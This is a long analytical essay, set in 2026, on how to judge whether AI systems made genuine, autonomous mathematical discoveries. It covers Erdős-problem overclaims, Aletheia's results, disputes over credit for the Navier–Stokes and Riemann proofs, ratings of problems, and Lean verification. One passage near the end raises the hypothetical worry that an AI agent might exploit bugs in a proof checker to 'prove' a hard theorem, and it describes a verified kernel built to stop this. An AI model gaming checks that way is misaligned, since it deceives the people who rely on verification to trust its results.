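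The cost of checking also matters, even where experiments are fairly quick. OpenAI's model produced published results on about 9 percent of the problems in its October release, close to the 11 percent of its small proteins that bound. In mathematics, a program can cheaply discard a bad formal proof. A laboratory had to make and test all 322 proteins to find the 35 that worked, even after specialized software had screened them. A system that is usually wrong can be extremely productive when failures are cheap to recognize, which is also why automated searches do well in areas with trustworthy simulations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions quantum-optics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

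Neither explanation fully covers theoretical physics, where a calculation needs no laboratory and Astra's calculations are nearly always right. Chandra and colleagues think the missing abilities are choosing interesting questions and switching to a better one when the original proves too hard. This is their impression from using the models, and they say they can't quantify it. It does fit the record, since people had posed the Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT precisely long before any machine worked on them, but nobody has put quantum gravity in a form where a proof would settle it. Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like Lean and proposes three checks for any candidate theory: that it obtains black-hole entropy by counting states, that it respects the symmetry of general relativity, and that it reduces to general relativity in the classical limit. Experts would still have to apply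 these checks, and a theory could pass all three and be wrong about nature.

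## How can one tell that a discovery is new and the AI's own?

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is new or that an AI thought of it. A discovery isn't new if somebody had already published the answer, and it isn't the AI's own if people supplied the decisive ideas. Either failure can occur without the other. A program working alone may rediscover a theorem published decades ago, and a mathematician may dictate a new proof to a chatbot that only tidies the wording. Judging novelty requires searching the literature, while judging autonomy requires knowing what happened during the work, which usually only the participants saw.

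### Answers that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had publicized the searches, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions but said this was still valuable because searching the literature is hard.

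Bubeck had a point, since specialists had overlooked those papers for years. But anyone who resolved a forecasting question using the site's labels would have counted ten discoveries when there were none.

Google DeepMind soon measured how common the problem was. Its agent Aletheia, built on the Gemini model, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it for errors and revises it. Tony Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open and reported the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

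| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the automatic checks | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade clearly | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Already solved in the literature | 8 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were useless because they relied on a reading of the problem that made it trivial. Most of the other thirteen problems already had a solution in print. Five solutions appeared to be new, less than one percent of the problems attempted, and the team thought these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. Feng and colleagues also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without giving a source. GPT-5, by contrast,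 had named the papers it found, so Bloom could see the mistake at once.

A follow-up paper from the same group, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), reports four autonomous solutions instead of five. It also proposes rating every AI-assisted result for autonomy and significance. For autonomy, a result gets an H if the work was mainly human, a C if it was a collaboration and an A if the AI worked essentially alone. For significance, it gets a 0 for negligible novelty, 1 for minor novelty, 2 for publishable research, 3 for a major advance and 4 for a landmark. The group claimed no 3s or 4s. Its best autonomous result was an A2, a calculation in arithmetic geometry. The Riemann proof is plainly a 4, and by Alpöge's account a C. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is also a 4, but people could argue for a long time about its autonomy rating.

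One way to rule out copying is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. First Proof, a test from early 2026, consisted of ten intermediate results from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians kept their proofs encrypted while AI systems tried the problems. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, systems solved most of the ten autonomously within a week. This is good evidence that the models can produce proofs they have not seen, though an intermediate result is a much smaller problem than a famous conjecture.

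An unpublished statement may also follow from a published one in two lines. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore count a theorem as new only if an agent could not easily prove it from what it already knew. They would measure this by the complexity of the proof relative to existing knowledge. The idea is right, but nobody can calculate that complexity for a serious theorem, so in practice experts have to judge whether the theorem is new.

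People are more likely to overstate how much of a famous problem an AI solved than to overlook an existing solution in a forgotten journal. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, write that FunSearch solved the open cap set problem, although it only improved a lower bound. A proof that is new as a whole may also rest on an approach that others had already worked out, which makes it hard to say whose discovery it was.

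### Dividing up a discovery

Chen and Jiang divide mathematical research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples. An AI can contribute to one of these and not to the others. In 2021 a neural network at DeepMind learned to predict one numerical property of a knot from several others. Its success suggested a pattern that mathematicians had not noticed, and they then worked out what it was and proved it. In most of the 2026 results, by contrast, an AI proved something that people had conjectured long ago.

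For a conjecture of that kind, it helps to ask who chose the problem, who chose the approach, who found the key step, who checked the proof and who wrote it up. The approach and the key step matter most for autonomy, because they contain what Fredkin's prize called the pivotal ideas. Checking matters least, because a computer can check a proof it did not discover, as one did in the final check of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

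### Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose this problem in 2000, but a rumour prompted the timing of OpenAI's attempt. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) gives OpenAI's account. On September 1, 2026, the company heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. A newly trained internal model was also producing strong results, so OpenAI tried it on all the remaining problems. The company later realized that the rumours were about Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge. They had been using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to study the Euler equations, and had proved that a frictionless fluid can blow up under a smooth external force.

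Even without any mathematics, a rumour of this kind is useful because it suggests that existing methods may be enough, which is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on an attempt. But OpenAI did not learn from the rumour which approach to take, and the company says it did not start with Navier–Stokes alone.

Much of the approach was already in the literature. In 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa showed how to make a frictionless fluid blow up under a force that was not perfectly smooth. Their flow contains a series of smaller and smaller structures, in which the larger ones stretch and strengthen the smaller ones. With Fan Zheng they then extended the method to fluids with a weakened form of friction. OpenAI's result needed a smooth force and full friction, which is a large step beyond theirs. The agents had a cached copy of the internet, so they could have read the earlier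 papers.

Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a problem about the Euler equations. OpenAI considered their result promising and moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Codex collected useful findings from separate groups of agents, and these went into later prompts. The effort grew to about 10,000 agents. After they had a solution, the formal proof took another 17 hours. On this account, the agents found the key step, but people made at least one important decision, to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. If a person also chose the Euler problem as the starting point, that person supplied part of the approach.

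Buckmaster had put drafts of the Euler work into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether its new model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says the company first told him that the model did not "look up" user data, which left the question about training unanswered. He made no accusation, saying, "I do not know what their model did, or how." OpenAI later investigated and ruled out any influence, through training or otherwise, from what he had typed into Codex over the previous two months. It also said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying OpenAI copied it.

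That is fair on the evidence, although only OpenAI can inspect most of it. The company's denial also does not refute part of Buckmaster's complaint. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that he says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his work with Alpöge. OpenAI agrees that it heard a rumour but denies having seen the mathematics, so his claim and its denial could both be true.

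The two sides also discussed how to announce the results. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck suggested that Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler proof before OpenAI released its own result. Another suggestion was that Buckmaster write a paper presenting OpenAI's work. If he had accepted, later readers would have seen a human expert's name on an AI's proof and might well have rated it as a collaboration.

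### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody disputes that Alpöge and Claude both contributed to this proof. Alpöge chose the problem long before Claude existed. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes a passage of his announcement in which he says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis "in decades". He therefore tried to learn every tool he might one day recognize in the problem.

He also takes credit for much of the approach. He says he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and chose where to apply them. He calls one of the ideas "already new and shocking". His timeline of the work starts with OpenAI's determinant result, so some of the ingredients apparently came from a different company's AI.

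Claude took over at the key step, where it proposed the length of the chain of theta lifts. Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude and Alpöge produced the formal proof together. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), they never produced a readable one because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership.

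Readers drew opposite conclusions from this. Borretti complained that the announcement makes Claude central and humanity marginal. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called Alpöge the driver of "a deeply collaborative process" that took months, and argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Both relied mainly on what Alpöge had written. He was in the best position to know, but he works for the company that sells Claude and was describing one of the great moments of his life. His account is probably honest, but it is one person's recollection, and people are not very good at remembering which of two partners had an idea first.

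Marcus infers that Claude needed guidance because it received so much, but a good student may also receive help they could have done without. An earlier attempt provides better evidence. In August 2026 somebody asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and then contributed little except encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which seems to have helped Claude get over its initial doubts. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct of the request.

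The failure in August gives Marcus some support, but Alpöge's guidance was not the only change between then and November. OpenAI also published its determinant result, and Anthropic released newer models.

### What would settle it?

The most direct test of autonomy is to publish everything that people and the AI wrote to each other. A useful record would include the failed attempts and any hints, because an innocent-looking prompt may be the fortieth version of one that failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a partial record of an eleven-day run in August 2026, with a timeline, a running count of the theorems proved and verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning. But the company selected the excerpts, and the run translated a known theorem into Lean instead of discovering one. OpenAI's October release included prompts for only ten results. Even a complete record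 for Navier–Stokes would be difficult to use, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, which would take a person about five years to read at one a minute without sleeping.

One can avoid having to interpret old conversations by rerunning the experiment, giving the model only the statement of the problem and seeing whether it finds the answer again. The wording has to be neutral, because "find a counterexample" reveals which way the answer goes, and the model must not be able to look up the published solution. The clearest case is the hypergraph problem on Epoch AI's list, which models from three companies solved in Epoch AI's standard setup. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes close, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found the main argument on the same date, Anthropic's with no human input. The two companies watch each other closely, so their results are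 not perfectly independent, but they are still strong evidence that no particular mathematician's guidance was essential. OpenAI says that most of its October results also came from a single prompt, but outsiders could not repeat those runs because they did not have access to the model.

The Riemann proof is harder to rerun fairly. A model trained after November 20 may have learned the solution from its training data, so the rerun needs an older model, and companies retire those. The model would also have to start from the hypothesis alone, without Alpöge's combination of ideas. If it succeeded, Marcus would be wrong. He might still be wrong after a few failures, because a model capable of finding the proof might succeed only once in a hundred attempts.

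A training cutoff is the date after which a model has seen no new data. If the cutoff falls before anyone had the key ideas, and the model has no access to the web, it cannot have copied them. First Proof meets this standard, and so do the unpublished physics calculations in TheoPhysEval, at least when the models worked offline. The approach in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cannot meet it, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published theirs years earlier. As for the drafts that Buckmaster put into Codex, a cutoff before he wrote them would be better evidence that the model had not copied them than an assurance about two months of prompts. The Riemann proof also fails the test, because its main idea descends from Stepanov's 1969 argument and Alpöge supplied newer ideas during the work. Almost any human proof would fail too, because mathematicians build on what they read. A cutoff is therefore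 more useful for ruling out plagiarism than for measuring originality.

Whether anyone would have found the result without the AI is a bad resolution criterion, though many people prefer that question and it is a natural one for historians. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that she and the other reviewers could have found the unit distance counterexample if they had spent the same time looking. She may be right, but they had not found it. In the Riemann case, Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft therefore does not show that a human proof was imminent, though a repaired version might one day show that a person could have found one.

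The question also has a logical flaw when two parties are both necessary. If a safe has two locks, the holder of either key can truthfully say that it would have stayed shut without their key. Alpöge and Claude may both have been indispensable to the proof, and one being indispensable doesn't reduce the other's share. A panel of experts, such as the one the LEAP forecasting survey relies on, can weigh the contributions but cannot observe what would have happened without one of them.

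In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that when a paper is evaluated as human research, people should get no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. They would get credit only for what is left, which might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or responsibility for the result. Guo would also have mathematicians disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature, repairing a proof or drafting, because this is easier to state honestly than the percentage of the work AI did.

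Subtraction is difficult because the tools keep improving. If a person's work was indispensable in March, the tools may be able to reproduce it by October. A milestone would have to specify the date of the tools as well as the date of the discovery.

Some mathematicians already apply a similar rule to themselves. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained a much simpler version through conversations with GPT-6 Astra, and Terence Tao called it "particularly elegant". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Green wrote "no human originality is claimed". Three other people then used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic to adjust Green's version, and one of the results is three pages long. Dividing credit for that proof among four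 people and two companies' models would be hopeless, but a milestone needs only the first proof of a theorem, which usually has fewer contributors.

### A stricter standard

All these tests are for questions that people supplied, but the ten criteria of Barkeshli and colleagues describe an agent that proposes its own theorems and definitions. The agent works in a language in which it can express new concepts, and it produces proofs that others can verify. It selects the interesting theorems and definitions and gives reasons for the choice, for example that a theorem would shorten many other proofs. It can plan a research programme, and there are independent ways to confirm that it chose well. If it adds its discoveries to what it knows and starts again, it keeps finding new ones without limit.

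These are criteria for a system, and a single result can only be evidence that a system meets some of them. The Riemann proof is verifiable and undoubtedly new, and the chain of theta lifts may count as a new concept. But Riemann proposed the theorem in 1859, and Alpöge decided that it was worth pursuing. People also posed all 4,000 problems in the October release, so it did not meet the standard either. Barkeshli and colleagues had several leading models rate how well existing systems meet the criteria, which is quick but relies on AI to judge whether a system has good taste.

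Claude's much smaller result of August 2026 comes closer in one respect, because nobody had asked for it. According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out what was new in it and how it related to earlier work.

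## How can one fix in advance which problems count as major?

Nobody had asked for Claude's result of August 2026, so nobody had said beforehand how much it would matter, and people can decide that afterwards. A sceptic can call any problem easy once a machine has solved it, and a company can call an obscure problem famous. Both claims are hard to refute, because mathematicians do misjudge difficulty and almost every problem is well known to some group of people.

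An open problem is not necessarily a major one. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce open problems at will, for example by asking for a digit of pi too far along for any computer to reach. He compares worthwhile problems to drinking water, which can be scarce even in a country surrounded by ocean. People have identified worthwhile problems by listing them by name, asking specialists to rate them, counting how often papers mention them, and working out what would follow from an answer.

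### Named lists

One way to fix in advance which problems count as major is to use a published list, such as David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 or the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven from 2000. A problem counts if it is on the chosen list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both, so nobody can plausibly say after it is proved that it was never important.

Some of Hilbert's problems have no definite answer. The sixth is to put physics on an axiomatic basis, and people can argue indefinitely about whether anyone has done so. Another problem turned out to be easy, and Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved it within the year. The Clay institute avoided the vagueness by having experts write detailed problem statements, although critics still found what they called a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement.

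A short list also leaves out many major problems. The Clay list has only one problem from theoretical computer science, P versus NP, so neither a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture nor a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would count toward the milestone.

Problems on famous lists also attract more effort. OpenAI tried its new model on every remaining Millennium problem in September 2026, so success there may overstate how well the model would have done on problems that nobody was watching. Ten days after that attempt began, 25 Fields medallists objected to the practice in a declaration published in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solutions are only a proxy for understanding and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

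### Ratings by specialists

Epoch AI's list of open problems began in early 2026 with 14 entries and had 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Each problem goes into one of four tiers, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines mostly by how other mathematicians would react to a solution. The examples come from the first 14.

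| Tier | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old; at least two independent teams have tried it; connected to broader questions | Construct networks of a given size that avoid certain patterns of triangles |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy for their typical work to be at this level, but few people outside the subfield would care | Construct surfaces of a certain kind with as many singular points as one likes |
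| Major Advance | A typical researcher in a field as broad as number theory would take the time to understand the outline | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know; a candidate for one of the best results of the year | Find a method that tells whether one can undo a knot by passing the string through itself once |

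Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes its list as "a preregistration of the interestingness" of the problems. It also names circumstances that would make a solution less impressive. People might supply the main idea, an overlooked paper might already contain most of the answer, a supercomputer might find the solution by searching, or the checking program might accept something weaker than the mathematician had in mind. A sceptic who raises one of these points after a solution is therefore applying a standard that was set in advance.

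Epoch AI chose the lower tier whenever it was unsure, because it would be "disappointing" to downgrade a problem after somebody had solved it. It did something similar on July 31, 2026, when, according to its change log, it removed a hypergraph problem that "in hindsight" fell below the minimum standard. This was apparently the first problem on the list that an AI had solved. The decision was defensible, since the conjecture dated from 2019 and the lowest tier now required problems to be at least ten years old. But it shows how easily a rating changes after a solution, even when the raters have publicly resolved to prevent this. An earlier rating is useful for a milestone only if it stays on record and is used to judge whether the milestone has been met.

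The upper tiers were unstable for other reasons. Epoch AI removed the knot problem on the same day because its program could not reliably recognize a correct solution. Rating a problem's importance in advance also doesn't settle who gets credit for solving it. In August, a team of people working with AI solved the M23 problem. Epoch AI at first credited the people, because one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for such solutions and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses that require a choice between the two.

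Another problem with defining a breakthrough as "one of the best results of the year" is that the standard changes with each year's results. This was probably hard to see in July. OpenAI published results on 372 problems in a single day that October, so a theorem that would have been a highlight of 2024 might not stand out in 2026. A rating intended to last should compare results with the mathematics of a fixed year.

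Specialists also disagree about which problems to include. In a commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom expects every mathematician to see some problem on the list and wonder why it is there, and Litt says he does not care for some of them. The original contributors estimated how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. Their estimates ranged from one week to ten years, and they generally warned that these might be no better than noise.

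### Problems chosen because a computer can check the answer

Epoch AI's list also requires that a program be able to check a proposed solution. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark that starts from the same requirement. AI agents searched the literature for suitable problems, and experts narrowed the results to 113. Every answer must be a definite object such as a number, a polynomial or a network. One task gives the first few digits of a constant, 1.77425, and requires an exact formula. The checking program compares a proposed formula with the true value to as many as 20 decimal places. Other tasks require an object that breaks a published record or an object that nobody has yet found.

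Wang and colleagues want their problems to be significant, but they mean only that the problems come from the literature or from active research, a much lower standard than Epoch AI's. They sort the problems into levels, from 0 for those already solved to 3 for those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. They assigned the levels themselves and describe them as a guide, not an objective score. Most leading models solved under 10 percent of the problems, but the tests produced six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol.

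Automatic checking makes it easy to run the same test on every new model, but it limits the test to mathematics that a program can check. Romik notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could have qualified for Epoch AI's list, because a program can check a single zero off the critical line, but a proof could not have qualified. In July 2026 he predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly concern counterexamples or rare objects. By October OpenAI's model had written its 199-page proof about the zeta function. Someone who followed only automatically checked benchmarks would have seen constructions and records, and could easily have concluded that AI was good at nothing else.

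Some of the problems may also have no solution. Epoch AI estimates that the share of such problems is very likely at least 10 percent and probably less than 40 percent, which means between 5 and 20 problems on a list of 50. A threshold of solving 90 percent of the list may therefore be impossible to reach.

Epoch AI decided against using Lean for this list partly because it wanted to test mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalize. It has since added a second list that uses Lean, *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove or disprove 68 of Erdős's conjectures, so a general theorem counts as much as a counterexample.

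### How often papers mention a problem

Ranking open problems by how often they are mentioned avoids asking anyone for an opinion about a particular problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks problems this way and counts those that people and machines have resolved. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis appeared on December 2, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four.

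The 32 problems resolved in the second half of 2026 amount to a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the old record. Mathematicians resolved at most 31 in the 34 years to 2025, or about 0.9 a year, so the new rate is at least 70 times the old average.

The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it doesn't measure autonomy, but it is still convincing. Even if eight of the 32 solutions turned out to be mistaken or to owe little to AI, the other 24 would still be 12 times the old record. Something clearly changed in 2026, whoever had the key idea in the Riemann proof, and it is hard to think of a cause other than AI.

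djbinder also compared the kinds of result. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and about a quarter of the results that people had obtained in the previous decade. This is good evidence against a common view. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* puts AI's advances into two categories, counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The first is no larger for AI than for people. The figures cannot test the second, since they do not show whether a proof's methods were new.

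Counting how often papers mention a problem measures attention, which depends on more than importance. Busy fields produce more papers, so their problems rank higher. A question that people phrase differently each time is harder to search for than a conjecture with a distinctive name. Recent problems have had little time to collect mentions, and mathematicians may seldom write about a problem they consider hopeless. A simple count also treats a paper that names a conjecture once in its introduction the same as one that relies on the conjecture throughout.

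The timing of the count also matters, because solving a problem prompts a burst of papers about it, which can raise its rank. A list used as a threshold should therefore be based only on papers published before a fixed date. djbinder chose the method after most of the results were known, so the analysis is a retrospective measurement, not a successful prediction.

### What depends on the answer

Mathematicians often prove theorems on the assumption that some conjecture is true. One could list these theorems in advance and call a conjecture major if enough of them depend on it. This is probably closest to what mathematicians mean by importance, and it would have put the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis near the top. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed the work that assumed it, while the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the support from hundreds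 of results. A criterion has to count both proofs and refutations as solutions.

Many of the consequences expected from a famous result can follow from a weaker theorem proved earlier. Most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis came with OpenAI's zero-free strip theorem in October. Judged by consequences, that theorem was a larger event than the full proof in November, but a list containing only the hypothesis would give it no credit. Few people would have thought to list it separately. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who described it as a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

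It is even harder to foresee what a new method will be good for. The unit distance counterexample brought deep results from algebraic number theory into combinatorics, where Bloom thinks they will remain useful, but hardly anyone would have given this as a reason to care about the problem. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Bloom thinks it may take years or decades to see how important a solution is. That is too long for most forecasting questions, which can use only the consequences known beforehand.

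### Are old and famous problems difficult?

None of these methods measures difficulty. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which Hilbert said he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the youngest people in the audience might live to see one of Fermat's Last Theorem. But he said nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The proofs came in the opposite order, in about 1930, 1995 and 2026.

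Age is an especially poor guide, since a problem may stay open only because few people have tried it. Erdős's problems have received very different amounts of attention. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of hard and interesting problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 entries on his website changed from open to solved, though some of these had been solved years earlier. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he looked through the 652 that were still open and picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. "AI solves an Erdős problem" is therefore nearly useless as a milestone unless it is limited to Bloom's 68.

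The number of serious attempts is better evidence than age, and Epoch AI asked its contributors to estimate it. Their estimates ranged from two mathematicians for some problems to as many as 100 for others. But this measures difficulty for people. OpenAI's October release roughly suggests that a problem's importance is only loosely related to its difficulty for a machine. ProofAtlas ranks problems on grounds such as fame, reach across fields and the significance of an answer, and its top 500 include 90 from the release. Even if OpenAI's model tried all 500, it got a result on 18 percent of them, compared with about 8 percent of the other 3,500 or so problems that OpenAI posed. The company may have spent more effort on the famous problems or been more willing to publish results about them, so the difference doesn't show that they were easier. But it is evidence against the idea that the model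 succeeded only on problems nobody had tried.

### One famous problem or a rate?

A single solution can depend on luck, a gap in the literature or a rumour that makes a company spend millions of dollars. A success rate can correct for this only if we know how many problems were tried, and a fixed list supplies that number. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the usual announcements as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publicize their successes and seldom mention their failures.

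The available rates from 2026 differ by a factor of ten:

| List | Problems | Solved, at least in part | Share | Who tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problems still open in January | 6 | 2 in full | 33% | Anyone, at any cost |
| djbinder's most mentioned | 100 | 32 | 32% | Anyone, at any cost, in six months |
| ProofAtlas' top 500 | 500 | 90 | 18% | OpenAI's internal model, October release |
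| All problems that OpenAI posed | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% | The same model |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | 2 | 3% | GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem |

The other four models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none of the 68. Adamczewski and Bloom's budget does not explain the gap between 3 and 9 percent, since $300 is within the estimated cost of an average October result. But GPT-6 Astra was a public model and had to write its proofs in Lean, and Bloom had chosen hard problems. Counting only the October results with complete Lean proofs would lower OpenAI's rate to about 4 percent. A threshold of "10 percent of major problems" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the list, the budget and the form of the answer.

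The Millennium problems give almost the same share as djbinder's hundred, but this is partly a coincidence. If each of the six had a 32 percent chance of being solved in 2026, there was about a one in ten chance that none would be. A forecaster watching only those six could then have missed the largest change in the history of mathematics. Relying on a single problem was even riskier. A milestone based on the Riemann hypothesis was met in November, but after the same six months of progress, one based on P versus NP was still unmet in December.

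A rate also tends to give an earlier signal, which matters to anyone who wants to use the milestone as a trigger. Several well-known problems had been solved by the end of October, so the year's count had probably passed the old record of four some weeks before the Riemann proof.

One problem with rates is that the results are not independent, because one new model or idea can solve a whole batch of problems. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on the zero-free strip, and Bloom expects progress to come in bursts separated by long quiet periods. Another problem is that lists run out. If AI and mathematicians solve 32 problems every six months, only four of djbinder's hundred will be left by the end of 2027. If they instead solve 32 percent of the remaining problems every six months, about 31 will be left. The second assumption is more reasonable because the remaining problems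 are likely to be harder, though the models will also be better. In either case, the number solved per year must eventually fall even if AI keeps improving, so a rate works best as a threshold while most of the list is unsolved.

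## When does a discovery count as established?

Any count of solved problems depends on when a problem counts as solved. For most of the history of mathematics, specialists decided this by reading the proof and checking it for mistakes, so by the time they accepted a result they also understood it. The computer proofs of the four-colour and Kepler theorems had already put this practice under strain, and it failed for the Riemann proof. Computers confirmed the proof on the day Alpöge released it, and mathematicians quickly accepted the result, but two weeks later hardly anyone could explain why the proof works. The Riemann hypothesis has therefore been established since November 2026 if a correct proof is enough, but not yet if people must also understand the proof.

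### What Lean guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from Lean's axioms, provided the checking software works. A person still has to check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example. Two lines of Lean define Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. The definition compiles and looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon come to light. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. The committee examining OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem noticed a fault of this kind in its first formal version.

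Some formal statements are very long. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which does not yet contain all the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof would rule out a faulty definition that left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false. But a definition loose enough to add extra groups to the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal that error.

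Sometimes the code doesn't cover the main theorem at all. According to Xena, this is true of about 38 of the 290 theorems (13 percent) in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. A Lean file therefore doesn't show that a paper's main result has been verified. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

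An official problem statement may differ from the question people want answered. The Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly. Under C and D, a flow can break down, or blow up, but the solver may choose an outside force, so A and C could both be true. OpenAI announced that it had proved C and D, which left open whether an unforced fluid can blow up. Scientific American called the problem "as written" solved, but not the problem "as many experts imagine it". A proof checker cannot be used to decide which of those problems should count, but the mathematicians' November proof of unforced blow-up made that decision unnecessary in this case.

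The checking software can also be wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI models helped people find a cluster of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might look for such a bug and exploit it instead. Breitner considers this worry theoretical, since he has not seen an agent try it without being asked.

He nevertheless spent part of his parental leave on a remedy, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it is reliable. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. So unless set theory contradicts itself, con-leche's method can't approve a false theorem. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might still introduce an error. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another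 programming language, Rust, because the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

### One day in November

Stating the Riemann hypothesis formally was the easy part. Mathlib does it in one line, which a number theorist can compare with Riemann's version in a minute.

The 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann Hypothesis took more work. On November 20, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

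| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 | No errors |
| Recheck every file with Lean's own kernel | about 18:17 | All accepted |
| nanoda, on the whole proof | 19:05 | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the whole proof | 21:19 | Accepted after 3 minutes |
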